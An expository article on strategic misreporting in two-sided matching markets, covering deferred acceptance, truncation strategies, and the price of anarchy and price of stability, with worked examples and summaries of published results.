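# Price of anarchy and price of stability in matching markets where agents misreport their preferences

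## Matching, misreporting and the two ratios

In a matching market, people care whom they are matched with, and price alone does not determine the matches. Examples include the markets that match medical graduates with hospitals and pupils with schools. Participants often send ranked lists of partners or places to a clearing house instead of negotiating. A fixed procedure, called the matching mechanism, then uses the lists to produce a matching, which assigns agents on one side to agents, places or items on the other.

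Nobody can check whether a preference list is honest, so someone who understands the mechanism may get a better partner by submitting a false one. Roth (1982) recounts in *The Economics of Matching* that incentives to misreport led to a complete revision, in the early 1950s, of the procedure that placed American medical graduates in hospitals. If many people misreport at once, the matching may be worse or, less obviously, better than honest lists would have produced. It may also leave two people who prefer each other to their assigned partners.

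Two ratios measure the effect at equilibria, which are sets of lists where no participant can gain by changing only their own. The price of anarchy compares the best achievable result with the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best equilibrium. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou coined "price of anarchy", and researchers have used it widely for computer networks and for traffic, where drivers choose their roads selfishly, as participants in a matching market choose what to list.

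### Stable matchings and deferred acceptance

Much of the literature calls the two sides of a market men and women, whatever the market. Each man strictly ranks the women, each woman strictly ranks the men, and anyone may prefer staying single to some partners. A blocking pair is a man and a woman who prefer each other to their partners in the matching. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody with a partner would rather be single.

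Stability matters most where nobody can force participants to accept the result, because a blocking pair would do better to ignore the clearing house and make its own arrangement. Sometimes participants can be forced, and Roth gives the example of the "letter of intent" that stops a high-school athlete from talking to other colleges after signing.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 that a stable matching always exists, by giving a procedure that finds one. In deferred acceptance (DA) one side proposes and the other receives:

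1. Every man proposes to the woman at the top of his list.
2. Every woman holds the best acceptable offer she has and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list, and each woman again keeps the best offer among the new ones and the one she was holding.
4. When no rejected man has anyone left to ask, the held offers become the matching.

A market with two men and two women shows how the procedure works. Man 1 prefers woman 1 and man 2 prefers woman 2, but woman 1 prefers man 2 and woman 2 prefers man 1. Each man values his first choice at 10 and his second at 9, while each woman values her first choice at 10 and her second at 1. Everyone values staying single at 0. Each cell below gives the man's value, then the woman's.

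| | Woman 1 | Woman 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 10, 1 | 9, 10 |
| Man 2 | 9, 10 | 10, 1 |

With honest lists and men proposing, man 1 proposes to woman 1 and man 2 to woman 2. Each woman holds her only offer, so the procedure stops after one round. Welfare, the sum of agents' true values for their assignments, is 10 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 22. If the women propose instead, each gets her first choice and welfare is 9 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 38. Both matchings are stable because in each one, everyone on one side has their first choice and so would not join a blocking pair.

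DA yields a stable matching in every market. If a man prefers some woman to his final partner, he has already proposed to her and she has rejected him. Women only replace a partner with a man they prefer, so she prefers her final partner to him.

DA also gives every man the best partner he has in any stable matching. Otherwise, at some point a woman would be the first to reject a man whom some stable matching pairs with her, keeping a rival instead. No woman whom the rival could have in a stable matching would have rejected him yet, so he would like this woman at least as much as any of them. In the stable matching that pairs her with the rejected man, she and the rival would then prefer each other to their partners and block the matching, which contradicts its stability. By a similar argument, each woman gets the worst partner she has in any stable matching. The 22 and the 38 above are an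 example of this conflict between the sides.

### Who can gain by lying

Suppose woman 1 strikes man 1 off her list and claims that only man 2 is acceptable. This is a truncation, a misreport that cuts partners from the bottom of a list and keeps the order of the rest. The men propose as before, but woman 1 rejects man 1. He then proposes to woman 2, who is holding man 2's proposal but prefers man 1, so she rejects man 2. Man 2 proposes to woman 1, and she accepts. This moves the market from the matching worth 22 to the one worth 38. Each woman gains 9, although only woman 1 misreported, and each man loses 1.

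Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved that no man can gain by misreporting when the men propose. *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings* (Bailey and Tovey, 2025) credits Roth with an independent proof a year later. Roth's argument compares two runs of DA, one with honest lists and one in which a single man lies and ends up no worse off.

He can get the same partner with the simpler lie of putting her at the top of his list, so it is enough to consider lies of that kind. Roth then shows that such a lie leaves no other man worse off either, so every man who proposes to a woman in the lying run also proposes to her in the honest run. A man who finds his partner in the last round of the honest run must be the only man who ever proposes to her in that run, because otherwise she would have rejected someone and there would have been another round. She therefore receives no proposals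 from other men in the lying run, and the two end up together there as well.

Roth repeats the reasoning backwards, round by round. If a man found his partner in an earlier round, the best of the other suitors she turned down found his own partner later, so by the previous steps the lie does not change that suitor's match. He therefore still proposes to her and is still rejected, and only her original partner can have beaten him. The induction eventually reaches the liar, whose partner is also unchanged.

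A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting. DA is strategy-proof for the proposing side, but Roth proved that no mechanism that always returns a stable matching is strategy-proof for both sides. His proof needs only one example market, in which agents must rank everyone on the other side and so cannot truncate their lists.

| Man | His list of women | Woman | Her list of men |
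|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

This market has exactly two stable matchings, so a stable mechanism has to return one of them. Both pair man 2 with woman 3. Men 1 and 3 prefer the matching that pairs man 1 with woman 2 and man 3 with woman 1. Women 1 and 2 prefer the one that pairs man 1 with woman 1 and man 3 with woman 2.

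Whichever stable matching the mechanism returns, somebody gains by lying. If it returns the men's favourite, woman 1 gets man 3, her second choice. She can report the order 1, 2, 3, which moves man 2 above man 3. Under the reported preferences, she and man 2 block the men's favourite, and the only stable matching left is the women's favourite. Every stable mechanism must return it, so she gets man 1, her first choice. If the mechanism instead returns the women's favourite, man 1 gets woman 1, his second choice. He can report the order 2, 3, 1, so that he and woman 3 appear to block that matching. Only the men's favourite is then stable, and it gives him his first choice.

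Requiring stability makes it impossible to rule out gains from lying. If the men choose in a fixed order from the women still free, regardless of the women's lists, nobody can gain by lying. No other matching would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. But the result may well have blocking pairs.

Despite the theorem, a woman never gains under DA by misreporting who her first choice is, because once that man proposes she can do no better than accept. Roth also showed that no stable mechanism removes every incentive to misreport second, third or lower choices. He advised letting the individuals propose, so that the incentive to misreport is left with the institutions, whose lists are easier to audit, particularly if they rank by grades or exam scores.

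### The reporting game

When lying can benefit a participant, their best list depends on the lists others submit. Bailey and Tovey (2021), in *Conditions for Stability in Strategic Matching*, model this as a game in which every player knows the mechanism and everyone's true preferences. Each player submits a possibly false preference list, and the mechanism returns a matching that is stable with respect to the submitted lists. Players then judge that matching by their true preferences. The same model works for mechanisms that are not designed to produce stable matchings. In some versions only one side may misreport, and who may misreport greatly affects the outcome.

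A Nash equilibrium of the reporting game is a set of reports in which no player can gain by changing only their own report. Two players may still be able to gain by changing their reports together.

Write W(μ) for the welfare of a matching μ. For a market with given true values,

PoA = (highest W(μ) over all matchings) ÷ (lowest W at any Nash equilibrium)

PoS = (highest W(μ) over all matchings) ÷ (highest W at any Nash equilibrium)

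Both ratios are at least 1, and 1 means no loss. A mechanism's price of anarchy is the largest price of anarchy among all the markets under study, and its price of stability is defined likewise. Some authors instead divide the equilibrium value by the optimum, which gives ratios between 0 and 1, so a "price of anarchy of 1/2" in their papers is a price of 2 here.

In the two-by-two market where only the women can misreport, both matchings, worth 22 and 38, occur in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 38/22, about 1.73, and the price of stability is 1.

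"Stability" in "price of stability" refers to equilibrium, not to the absence of blocking pairs. However, some writers on matching use the same phrase for the welfare lost by requiring a stable matching.

The worst equilibrium of a game may be implausible. Bailey's doctoral thesis, *The Price of Deception in Social Choice* (2017), describes a majority election between A and B in which every voter prefers A but votes for B. With enough voters, no single voter can change the result, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although nobody would expect to see it. Reporting games have equilibria of this sort too, and a high price of anarchy may come from one of them. It is therefore worth checking what the players in the worst equilibrium are doing before concluding that a mechanism is dangerous.

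### Blocking pairs, the best total and the honest total

The formulas above use welfare, but any objective can take its place, and papers that use the term "price of anarchy" do not always measure the same thing.

In *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets*, Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak (2025) score a matching by the number of man-woman pairs that do not block it under true preferences. A market with n men and n women has n² possible pairs, so a stable matching scores n². The stability ratio of a matching is n² divided by its score, and their price of anarchy is this ratio at the worst equilibrium. If the worst equilibrium in a market with five men and five women has two blocking pairs, the price of anarchy is 25/23, or about 1.09.

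The measure has the advantage of needing only preference lists, not numerical values. In large markets, however, it can stay close to 1 even when many agents belong to blocking pairs. If a market has 100 men, 100 women and 100 blocking pairs, with every man in one of them, the ratio is 10,000/9,900, or about 1.01. The measure also does not reflect welfare. In the two-by-two market, both matchings are stable and have a ratio of exactly 1, although one is worth 38 and the other 22.

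Welfare has a different weakness because it depends on numbers that the lists do not contain. If the lists in the two-by-two market stay the same, but the men value their first and second choices at 10 and 1 and the women value theirs at 10 and 9, the honest men-proposing outcome is now worth 38 and the other matching 22. DA uses only the rankings, so it returns the same matching in both cases. Any statement about its welfare loss therefore rests on an assumption about how strong preferences may be and how to compare one person's with another's.

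The price of anarchy compares welfare at an equilibrium with welfare under the best possible matching. The truthful comparison measures the effect of misreporting instead, by dividing the welfare the same mechanism would produce from truthful reports by welfare at an equilibrium. In the two-by-two market, truthful reports give a welfare of 22. If woman 1 truncates her list and everyone else is honest, the market is in equilibrium with a welfare of 38, so the truthful comparison is 22/38, or about 0.58. A value below 1 means that misreporting has raised welfare.

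Bailey's price of deception is closely related, but differs in a way that matters for matching. He treats a mechanism as maximising an objective computed from the reports. The price of deception is the objective's value under honest reports divided by its value at the worst equilibrium, with both values calculated from true preferences. In one of his examples, a mechanism divides two divisible goods between two people to make the smaller of their utilities as large as possible. Person 1 values the goods at 50 each, and person 2 values them at 0 and 100. Honest reports give person 1 the first good and a third of the second, and both people get about 66.7. In the worst equilibrium, both claim to value only the second good. They split it, the tie-breaking rule gives person 1 the first good, and person 2 gets only 50. The price of deception is therefore 66.7/50, or 4/3.

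Honest reports maximise the objective by construction, so the price of deception can never fall below 1. The truthful comparison can, because deferred acceptance (DA) does not maximise total welfare. One could always invent an objective that DA maximises, such as one worth 1 at the matching DA picks from a given profile and 0 at every other matching. But as Bailey points out, such an objective only measures whether lying changes the outcome.

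For any one market and any one equilibrium with positive welfare, the measures fit together exactly:

optimum ÷ equilibrium = (optimum ÷ truthful) × (truthful ÷ equilibrium)

The left side is the loss used to compute the price of anarchy. The ratio of optimum to truthful welfare is the loss the mechanism would cause if everyone reported honestly. The ratio of truthful to equilibrium welfare is the truthful comparison, and it is the only factor that lying can change.

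In the two-by-two market, the mechanism's own factor is 38/22. At the equilibrium worth 38, the truthful comparison is 22/38, so the product of the two factors is 1 and nothing is lost. At the equilibrium worth 22, the truthful comparison is 22/22 = 1, so the loss is 1.73. The whole price of anarchy in this market therefore comes from how men-proposing DA handles truthful lists. A planner who blamed the 1.73 loss on strategic behaviour and forced the women to report truthfully would lock the market into its worse matching.

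The identity also relates Bailey's measure, the price of deception, to the price of anarchy. If a mechanism maximises the objective used to judge it, honest reports produce the optimum and the mechanism's own factor is 1. For a fixed set of true preferences, the price of deception then equals the price of anarchy of the reporting game. Bailey still prefers to keep the two concepts separate, because a planner would have to know everyone's private preferences to guarantee that optimum.

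Within a single market, the mechanism's own factor is the same at every equilibrium, so the equilibrium that is worst for the price of anarchy is also worst for the comparison with truthful reporting. Across several markets, the two factors can peak in different places. If the mechanism's factor is 5 and the misreporting factor is 1 in one market, and the values are swapped in another, the worst loss is 5, but the product of the two worst factors is 25. Multiplying a bound on the mechanism's loss under truthful reporting by a bound on the further loss from misreporting gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy, but the true value may be far lower.

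## Deferred acceptance when only the receiving side misreports

No man can gain by lying when the men propose, so the simplest reporting game to analyse has the men report truthfully and only the women choose which preferences to submit.

In the two-by-two market, woman 1's truncation worked only because woman 2 accepted man 1 after woman 1 rejected him, and rejected man 2. Had woman 2 preferred man 2, woman 1 would have ended up single. Truncation helps a woman only if the chain of rejections it starts ends with a better man proposing to her. A woman who knows everyone's preferences can work out exactly where to truncate her list.

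### How far to truncate

The answer depends on the fact that the same people are single in every stable matching. Every man does at least as well under men-proposing DA as in any other stable matching, so DA matches every man whom the other matching does. Every woman does at least as well in the other matching, so it matches every woman whom DA does. DA therefore matches at least as many men as the other matching and at most as many women. Since any matching has equal numbers of matched men and women, the two matchings must match the same number of each, and so the same people.

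If a woman cuts her list just below her best stable partner, the man she has in the stable matching that women like best, then every matching that is stable under the new lists pairs her with him. The matching that women like best is still stable, since she has only removed men she likes less than her partner in it. She is matched in it, so she is matched in every matching that is stable under the new lists, and every man left on her list is at least as good as her best stable partner. She cannot do better than him, because any matching that is stable under the new lists is also stable under the true ones. Any extra blocking pair would have to consist of her and a man she cut, and she prefers her partner to all of those men.

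This argument, which appears in the lecture notes *Note Two Sided Matching Theory* (2025), doesn't depend on the rules of DA, so it works for any mechanism that returns a stable matching. If a market has more than one stable matching, some woman can gain by truncating her list unless the mechanism picks the women's favourite, in which case some man can gain by truncating his. David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor proved the result for men-proposing DA in 1985 (recounted in Gupta, Iwama and Miyazaki, *Stable Nash Equilibria in the Gale-Shapley Matching Game*, 2015).

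A woman can do as well by truncating her true list as by telling any more elaborate lie. Suppose some lie gets her an acceptable man m while everyone else's lists stay fixed. The resulting matching would still be stable if she listed only m, so with that list she is matched in every stable matching. Now suppose she submits her true list, cut just below m, and ends up single. Then every man on it, including m, must have a partner he prefers to her. That matching would also be stable if she listed only m, which contradicts the fact that she is never single in a stable matching with that list. The truncated list must therefore get her m or someone better. Jaramillo, Kayı and Klijn (2014), in *On the Exhaustiveness of Truncation and Dropping Strategies in Many–to–Many Matching Markets*, credit this result to Roth and John Vande Vate and extend it to markets where other agents may have several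 partners. The result fails for an agent who can take several partners, and for a group of agents lying together.

Itai Ashlagi and Flip Klijn showed that when one woman truncates her preference list, no other woman ends up worse off and no man ends up better off. Women who truncate for their own benefit can therefore also help one another.

### Why every equilibrium is stable

Roth (1984) proved in *Misrepresentation and Stability in the Marriage Problem* that the equilibrium outcome is stable under the true preferences, even when every woman misreports hers.

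Suppose a man and a woman blocked an equilibrium matching. The man is honest and prefers her to his partner, so he proposed to her during the procedure and she rejected him. If she instead submits a list that moves him to the top and keeps the others in the same order, the procedure runs exactly as before until he proposes, and this time she keeps him to the end. She gains by changing only her own list, so the original lists were not an equilibrium. An equilibrium also cannot match a woman with a man she likes less than being single, because she could remove him from her list.

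Roth's theorem excludes equilibria in which anyone uses a weakly dominated report, meaning that some other report never does worse and sometimes does better. This condition is meant to ensure that the men report truthfully. Roth calls it "not a very substantive exclusion", since a man can do no better than tell the truth. But the proof needs it, because a man who lies may never propose to the woman he would form a blocking pair with, and equilibria in which proposers lie can be unstable.

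Conversely, if women may shorten their lists, every stable matching is the outcome of some equilibrium. In Gale and Sotomayor's construction, each woman lists only her partner in the stable matching. Each man reports honestly and proposes down his list until he reaches the one woman who will accept him. No woman can get a man she likes better by changing her list. Because the matching is stable, any such man prefers his own partner to her, so he proposes to that partner first and is accepted.

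Together, the two results show that the stability ratio is 1 at every equilibrium and that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable matchings. The welfare ratios can therefore be computed without considering the women's misreports. The price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the least valuable stable matching, and the price of stability is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the most valuable one.

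Some clearing houses require complete lists, which rules out truncation. Roth's proof that every equilibrium outcome is stable still works, since moving a man to the top does not shorten the list. But the converse, that every stable matching is an equilibrium outcome, can fail. In the two-by-two market with complete lists, each woman receives one proposal and must accept it, so her list has no effect and the men's favourite stable matching is the only possible outcome. Lin Zhou showed in 1991 that, with complete lists, a stable matching is an equilibrium outcome if and only if some set of women's lists produces it. Honest lists produce the men's favourite, so that matching is always an equilibrium outcome, even when the honest lists are not an equilibrium.

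Requiring complete lists can also make the women disagree about which equilibrium they want. When women can truncate their lists, their favourite stable matching is an equilibrium outcome, and no woman prefers any other equilibrium outcome. Klaus and Klijn (2016), in *Equilibria of Deferred Acceptance with Complete Lists*, gave a market with complete lists where no equilibrium outcome is best for every woman.

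A more serious limitation is that the formulas above assume each woman takes only one partner, so they do not carry over to hospitals or schools that report strategically and have several places. Suppose students propose and a hospital has two places. If the hospital moves a student it has been rejecting to the top of its list, it is sure to get that student. But it may lose its other student, who may have applied only because the rejected student had displaced him elsewhere. Roth's argument therefore fails, and equilibria can be unstable even when the students are honest. Jaramillo and colleagues report Jinpeng Ma's result that if every hospital truncates in equilibrium, the outcome is either the hospitals' favourite stable matching or an unstable one. According to *Equilibria under deferred acceptance* (2013), the number of filled places in such markets depends on which equilibrium is reached,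 and equilibrium welfare can lie outside the range set by the two sides' favourite stable matchings.

### The two-by-two market, with two sets of values

The equilibria worth 22 and 38 involve very different behaviour. To reach 38, it is enough for woman 1 to truncate her preference list, and woman 2 can report truthfully.

Honest lists produce the matching worth 22, but they are not an equilibrium, since either woman could gain by truncating hers. This matching is an equilibrium outcome only if both women put the man they like less at the top of their lists. If woman 2 ranked man 1 first, woman 1 could reject man 1 and wait for man 2 to propose. This plan fails only if woman 2 claims to prefer man 2, and the same applies with the women's roles reversed.

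This behaviour is odd because a woman never gains by misreporting her first choice and may lose him, so such a list is weakly dominated by the honest one. If the women avoid dominated lists, as Roth's theorem formally requires of everybody, the only remaining equilibrium welfare is 38 and the price of anarchy falls from 1.73 to 1.

Misreporting by the women does not necessarily improve welfare. Swapping the two sides' values leaves the rankings and the equilibria unchanged, but makes the matching the women prefer the worse one.

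| | Men 10 and 9, women 10 and 1 | Men 10 and 1, women 10 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare with honest lists | 22 | 38 |
| Welfare after woman 1 truncates | 38 | 22 |
| Price of anarchy | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Price of stability | 1 | 1 |
| Truthful comparison after woman 1 truncates | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Both prices, if women avoid dominated lists | 1 | 1.73 |
| Both prices, if lists must be complete | 1.73 | 1 |

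The price of anarchy and the price of stability do not change between the two columns, so a planner can't use either ratio to decide whether to worry about misreporting. The planner can use the comparison with truthful reporting instead. Requiring complete lists would guarantee the worse matching in the first column and the better one in the second.

### Which equilibrium the women reach

If the women can talk to each other, the natural plan is for each to cut her list just below her best stable partner, and DA then returns the women's favourite stable matching. Gale and Sotomayor showed that these lists form a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can change their lists together so that every member gains. *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2020) extends the result to markets where only some of the women are strategic. If every strategic woman cuts her list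 this way, they all get their best stable partners, and no group among them can improve on that.

Gale and Sotomayor hoped to show that strong equilibria always produce the women's favourite stable matching, but wrote that "unfortunately, this is not the case". A market with three men and three women provides a counterexample. Each person's preference list omits anyone they find unacceptable.

| Man | His list of women | Woman | Her true list of men |
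|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, 1 |

Honest lists pair each man with the woman of the same number. Women 1 and 2 would rather swap partners, and the matching after the swap is also stable. Woman 3 gets man 3, her first choice, in both matchings. If women 1 and 2 are honest but woman 3 submits the order man 1, man 3, she still gets man 3, because man 1 never needs to propose to her. But if woman 1 rejected man 1, he would propose to woman 3, who would keep him, and he would never reach woman 2. Woman 2 therefore cannot gain, whatever she and woman 1 do together, so she has no reason to reject man 2 and release him for woman 1. Woman 3 cannot gain because she has her first choice. The lists therefore form a strong equilibrium, and its outcome is the men's favourite stable matching.

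The equilibrium depends on woman 3 telling a lie that doesn't benefit her. Bailey and Tovey rule out such lies by assuming that agents are minimally dishonest, meaning that nobody submits a list if a more honest one would get them an equally good partner. They measure a lie by the number of pairs whose order it reverses, and they count staying single as an entry on the list, so truncation is also a lie. Under this assumption, woman 3 tells the truth, and one of the other two women can truncate successfully.

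Bailey and Tovey proved that every minimally dishonest equilibrium yields the women's favourite stable matching. They first show that the submitted lists have only one stable matching, since otherwise some woman could get a better partner by cutting her list short. Each woman must then rank men honestly down to her own partner, because correcting a lie there would not worsen her match. The men are honest throughout, so the outcome is also stable under the true preferences. Every woman does at least as well in the women's favourite matching as in the outcome, so that matching involves only the honest part of her list. It is therefore stable under the submitted lists too, and since those have only one stable matching, it must be the outcome.

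They also show that such an equilibrium always exists and is always a strong one. The women don't need to communicate, which is an advantage over assuming that every possible group of women has met and compared plans. A weaker version of the assumption is enough for the theorem, in which each agent only checks whether she could restore the true order of two adjacent entries on her list without getting a worse partner.

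Ma's result for markets where everyone has one partner supports the same prediction without appealing to honesty. If the women only truncate their lists, the equilibrium outcome is the stable matching they like best. Under any other outcome, some woman could do better by cutting her list further, so that it ends with her best stable partner. She would be sure of getting him because the other women's truncated lists still include their own best stable partners.

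So there are good reasons to expect the women's favourite when the women are well informed. How good that matching is depends on the values. It is the best matching available in the first column of the table above, and the worse of the two in the second.

### One liar in a large market

A single strategic woman can get most women in a large market much better partners. Kupfer (2018), in *The Instability of Stable Matchings*, studied markets with n men and n women whose preference lists are drawn uniformly at random. A person's rank is the position of their partner on their own list, so 1 is best. If everyone is honest and the men propose, the expected rank is about n/log n for a woman and about log n for a man. If one woman knows all the lists and truncates hers optimally while everyone else stays honest, the women's expected average rank falls to at most the order of log⁴ n. With probability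 approaching 1 as the market grows, almost every woman gets a man from roughly her top log² n choices.

The strategic woman gets her best stable partner by rejecting every man who proposes before him. Each man she rejects proposes to other women, and any man he displaces does the same, until one of them proposes to her. In a random market, her best stable partner usually takes a long time to arrive, since a man she likes that much is about as likely to propose late as early. The men's lists are random, so the proposals spread roughly evenly over the other women. A woman who has received proposals from k of the n men can expect to end up with about her (n/k)th choice. By the time the strategic woman stops, k is usually within logarithmic factors of n, so the other women also get partners they rank very highly.

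The result is asymptotic, and Kupfer concedes that the bounds are of little use for markets of realistic size. With n = 10,000, log⁴ n is about 7,200, which is far worse than the expected rank of about 1,090 under honest reporting. Kupfer's simulations are more informative. In markets of 100 to 10,000 people a side, simulated 100 times at each size, about half of the women got their best stable partner when one other woman was strategic. He conjectures that the true expected rank is of order log² n, or about 85 when n = 10,000.

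This makes the men worse off. In random markets of this kind, if the women's average rank in a stable matching is around k, the men's is around n/k. Ignoring constants, if everyone is honest in a market of 10,000, the average ranks are about 1,090 for women and 9 for men. If Kupfer's conjecture is right, one woman's lie changes these to about 85 and 118. The sum of the two averages falls from roughly 1,100 to 200, which is a large improvement if each step down a list is equally bad for everyone. But the other women can still gain by truncating their lists, so the market is not yet in equilibrium. Once the women reach their favourite stable matching, their average is about 9 and the men's is about 1,090, so the sum returns to roughly 1,100. By this measure, the best outcome is somewhere between the honest outcome and the equilibrium that the women prefer.

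Kupfer suspects, but does not prove, that very few strategic women are needed for this result, perhaps on the order of log n. His upper bound on the women's ranks holds for any stable mechanism, since men-proposing DA is the worst stable mechanism for women.

### How much a woman has to know

All these results assume that a strategic woman knows everyone else's preferences. If she does not, truncating her list may leave her single. Suppose woman 1 in the two-by-two market knows the men's lists but believes only with probability p that woman 2 prefers man 1. Reporting honestly gets her man 1 for certain, while truncating gets her man 2 with probability p and otherwise leaves her single. If she values man 2 at 10 and man 1 at 1, truncating gives her a higher expected value when p is above 0.1. If she values man 1 at 9 instead, p has to be above 0.9.

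In this market, uncertainty discourages the harmful lie much more than the helpful one, because truncation raised welfare when the women had values of 10 and 1. This is not a general safeguard, since a woman deciding whether to truncate takes no account of what the men lose. Kupfer makes a similar point about large markets, where a woman who badly wants a partner but hardly minds which one should report honestly, and then has no effect on anyone. However, Peter Coles and Ran Shorrer, as summarised by Jaramillo and colleagues, found settings with incomplete information where agents can truncate with little risk of ending up single and may gain a great deal.

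Other people may also change their lists after a woman has chosen hers. Gupta and colleagues give an example with five men and five women who must submit complete lists. Woman 4 is matched with man 4 but prefers man 5, so she moves man 3, her last choice, up to second place. When man 3 proposes, she accepts him and rejects man 4, who then proposes to woman 5 and displaces man 5. Man 5 then proposes to woman 4, who rejects man 3 for him. Temporarily accepting a man she does not want starts the chain of rejections, so reordering a list can have the same effect as truncating it.

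Woman 1 now tries the same trick and gets man 2, her first choice. This works only while woman 2 keeps submitting a false list, which leaves woman 2 with her true third choice. When woman 2 switches to her honest list, she gets man 2 back. Woman 1 is left with man 3, who is last on her true list, and woman 4 loses man 5. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a manipulation is safer if the resulting matching is stable under the true preferences, because an unstable matching always leaves some woman in a blocking pair with a reason to respond.

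Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, define a mechanism's RAT-degree (for "risk-avoiding truthfulness") as the smallest number of other agents whose preference lists an agent must know before she has a lie that is both safe and potentially profitable. A lie is safe if it can never leave her worse off than honesty, whatever the remaining agents report. A strategy-proof mechanism for n agents has degree n.

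For DA the degree is at least 1, so a woman who knows nobody's list has no safe lie. If she strikes a man off her list, he might have been the only one to propose to her, and if she swaps two men, they might have been the only two who did. With truncation allowed, the degree is at most 3, which the proof shows by embedding the two-by-two market in a larger one. Suppose woman 1 knows that men 1 and 2 both rank women 1 and 2 in their first two places, but in opposite orders, and that woman 2 ranks the same two men in her first two places. If woman 1 does too, and each woman's favourite is the man who prefers the other woman, nobody else can interrupt the chain of rejections. Woman 1 is then certain to get a better match by truncating her list, however many other people are in the market.

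If lists must be complete, the bound rises to 5. Woman 1 then also needs a third man, whom she can use the way woman 4 used man 3, and a third woman whose list she knows. Hartman and colleagues conjecture that 3 and 5 are the exact values. In plurality voting, by comparison, the degree is about half the number of voters.

A degree of 3 describes the luckiest case for the liar, in which she happens to know the preferences of the right three people and those preferences happen to fit. In most markets, three preference lists chosen at random would tell her almost nothing about where a rejected man will go. But the degree does not grow with the market, so adding participants does not by itself protect DA from a woman who knows her close rivals well. Hartman and colleagues leave open whether any stable mechanism would require the liar's knowledge to grow in proportion to the market.

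## How much total value stable matchings give up

When men report their preferences truthfully and women may shorten their lists, the price of anarchy of men-proposing deferred acceptance (DA) compares the total value of the best matching with that of the worst stable matching. The price of stability compares it with that of the best stable matching.

Computer scientists have bounded both ratios, almost always without considering misreporting. Emek, Langner and Wattenhofer (2011), in *The Price of Matching Selfish Vertices*, explicitly set aside incentives to lie. Anshelevich, Das and Naamad (2011), in *Anarchy, Stability, and Utopia*, define an equilibrium as a matching that no pair wants to leave. Their only result on lying concerns a different mechanism, which repeatedly matches the most valuable remaining pair. Under that mechanism, if everyone else is honest, no two people can both gain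 by misstating what their own match is worth.

The bounds still apply to the reporting game because its equilibrium outcomes are the same stable matchings. An upper bound on the loss relies only on every equilibrium outcome being stable, so it holds even if agents must submit complete lists. Showing that a loss can occur also requires the low-value stable matching to be an equilibrium outcome, which is automatic if the market has only one stable matching.

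### A loss without limit

In the market below, man 1 and woman 1 slightly prefer each other, while man 2 values woman 1 very highly and woman 2 values man 1 very highly. Each cell gives the man's value, then the woman's, and V is a large number.

| | Woman 1 | Woman 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 10, 10 | 9, V |
| Man 2 | V, 9 | 1, 1 |

Man 1 and woman 1 are each other's first choice, so every stable matching pairs them and leaves man 2 with woman 2. Welfare is 22. If the couples swapped partners, man 1 and woman 1 would lose 1 each and the other two would gain V − 1 each, making welfare 2V + 18. With V = 1,000, the ratio of the swapped matching's welfare to the stable one's is 2,018/22, or about 92, and it grows without limit as V does.

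This is the only stable matching, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy. The loss arises because man 1 and woman 1 ignore the value the others lose from their match, not because anyone lies. Honest lists produce the same matching and nobody can gain by changing them, so the truthful comparison is 1. Anshelevich and colleagues use a similar market to show that no general bound exists.

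The example depends heavily on comparing one person's values with another's. Rescaling everyone's values so that each person's first choice is worth 1 lowers the ratio to about 1.9.

### When both partners get the same value

The loss is much smaller if a match is worth the same to both partners. Anshelevich and colleagues give the example of two programmers who work as a pair and are judged by their joint output. If, in addition, no match has a negative value and staying single is worth 0, every stable matching has at least half the optimal welfare.

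To prove this, take any stable matching and a man and a woman who are paired in an optimal matching. They do not block the stable matching, so at least one of them has a stable match worth at least as much as their optimal one. Assign the optimal pair to that stable match. Each stable match has two members, and each member belongs to at most one optimal pair, so at most two optimal pairs are assigned to any stable match. The optimal matching is therefore worth at most twice as much as the stable one.

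A path of three possible matches shows that the bound is tight. Man 1 can match only with woman 1, and man 2 can match with woman 1 or woman 2.

| Possible match | Value to each partner |
|---|---|
| Man 1 and woman 1 | 1 |
| Man 2 and woman 1 | 1 + ε |
| Man 2 and woman 2 | 1 |

For any positive ε, man 2 and woman 1 prefer each other, so they match and leave the other two single. Welfare is 2 + 2ε, whereas the two outer matches would give 4. The ratio approaches 2 as ε shrinks. If ε is 0, the middle match is still stable because nobody strictly gains by leaving it, but the two outer matches together are also stable. The price of anarchy is then 2 and the price of stability drops to 1.

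When all the shared values differ, there is only one stable matching. The most valuable pair must be matched, then the most valuable pair among everyone else, and so on. Under DA, nobody can gain by lying in such a market, so the whole loss, up to a factor of 2, comes from requiring stability.

Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Stable Matching as Transport*, extend the factor of 2 to markets with a continuum of people and ask who bears the loss. They show that a planner who maximises the sum of e^(kv) over all pairs, where v is a pair's value, chooses a nearly stable matching when k is large, because a large k gives the best pairs far more weight than the worst. In the path with ε = 0.01, the planner prefers the single middle match once k exceeds about 69. They also simulated markets where people prefer partners who live nearby but also have some random tastes. Most couples did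 about as well under DA as in the welfare-maximising matching, but DA left a long tail of couples who did badly.

### Other patterns of preference

Anshelevich and colleagues also study markets where everyone agrees on how much each person is worth as a partner. The bound is again 2, because splitting each couple's total value equally between them changes neither the rankings nor the welfare of any matching, and it turns the market into one where partners get the same value. The loss comes entirely from people left single. If everyone finds a partner, each person contributes the same amount whoever that partner is, so the total is fixed.

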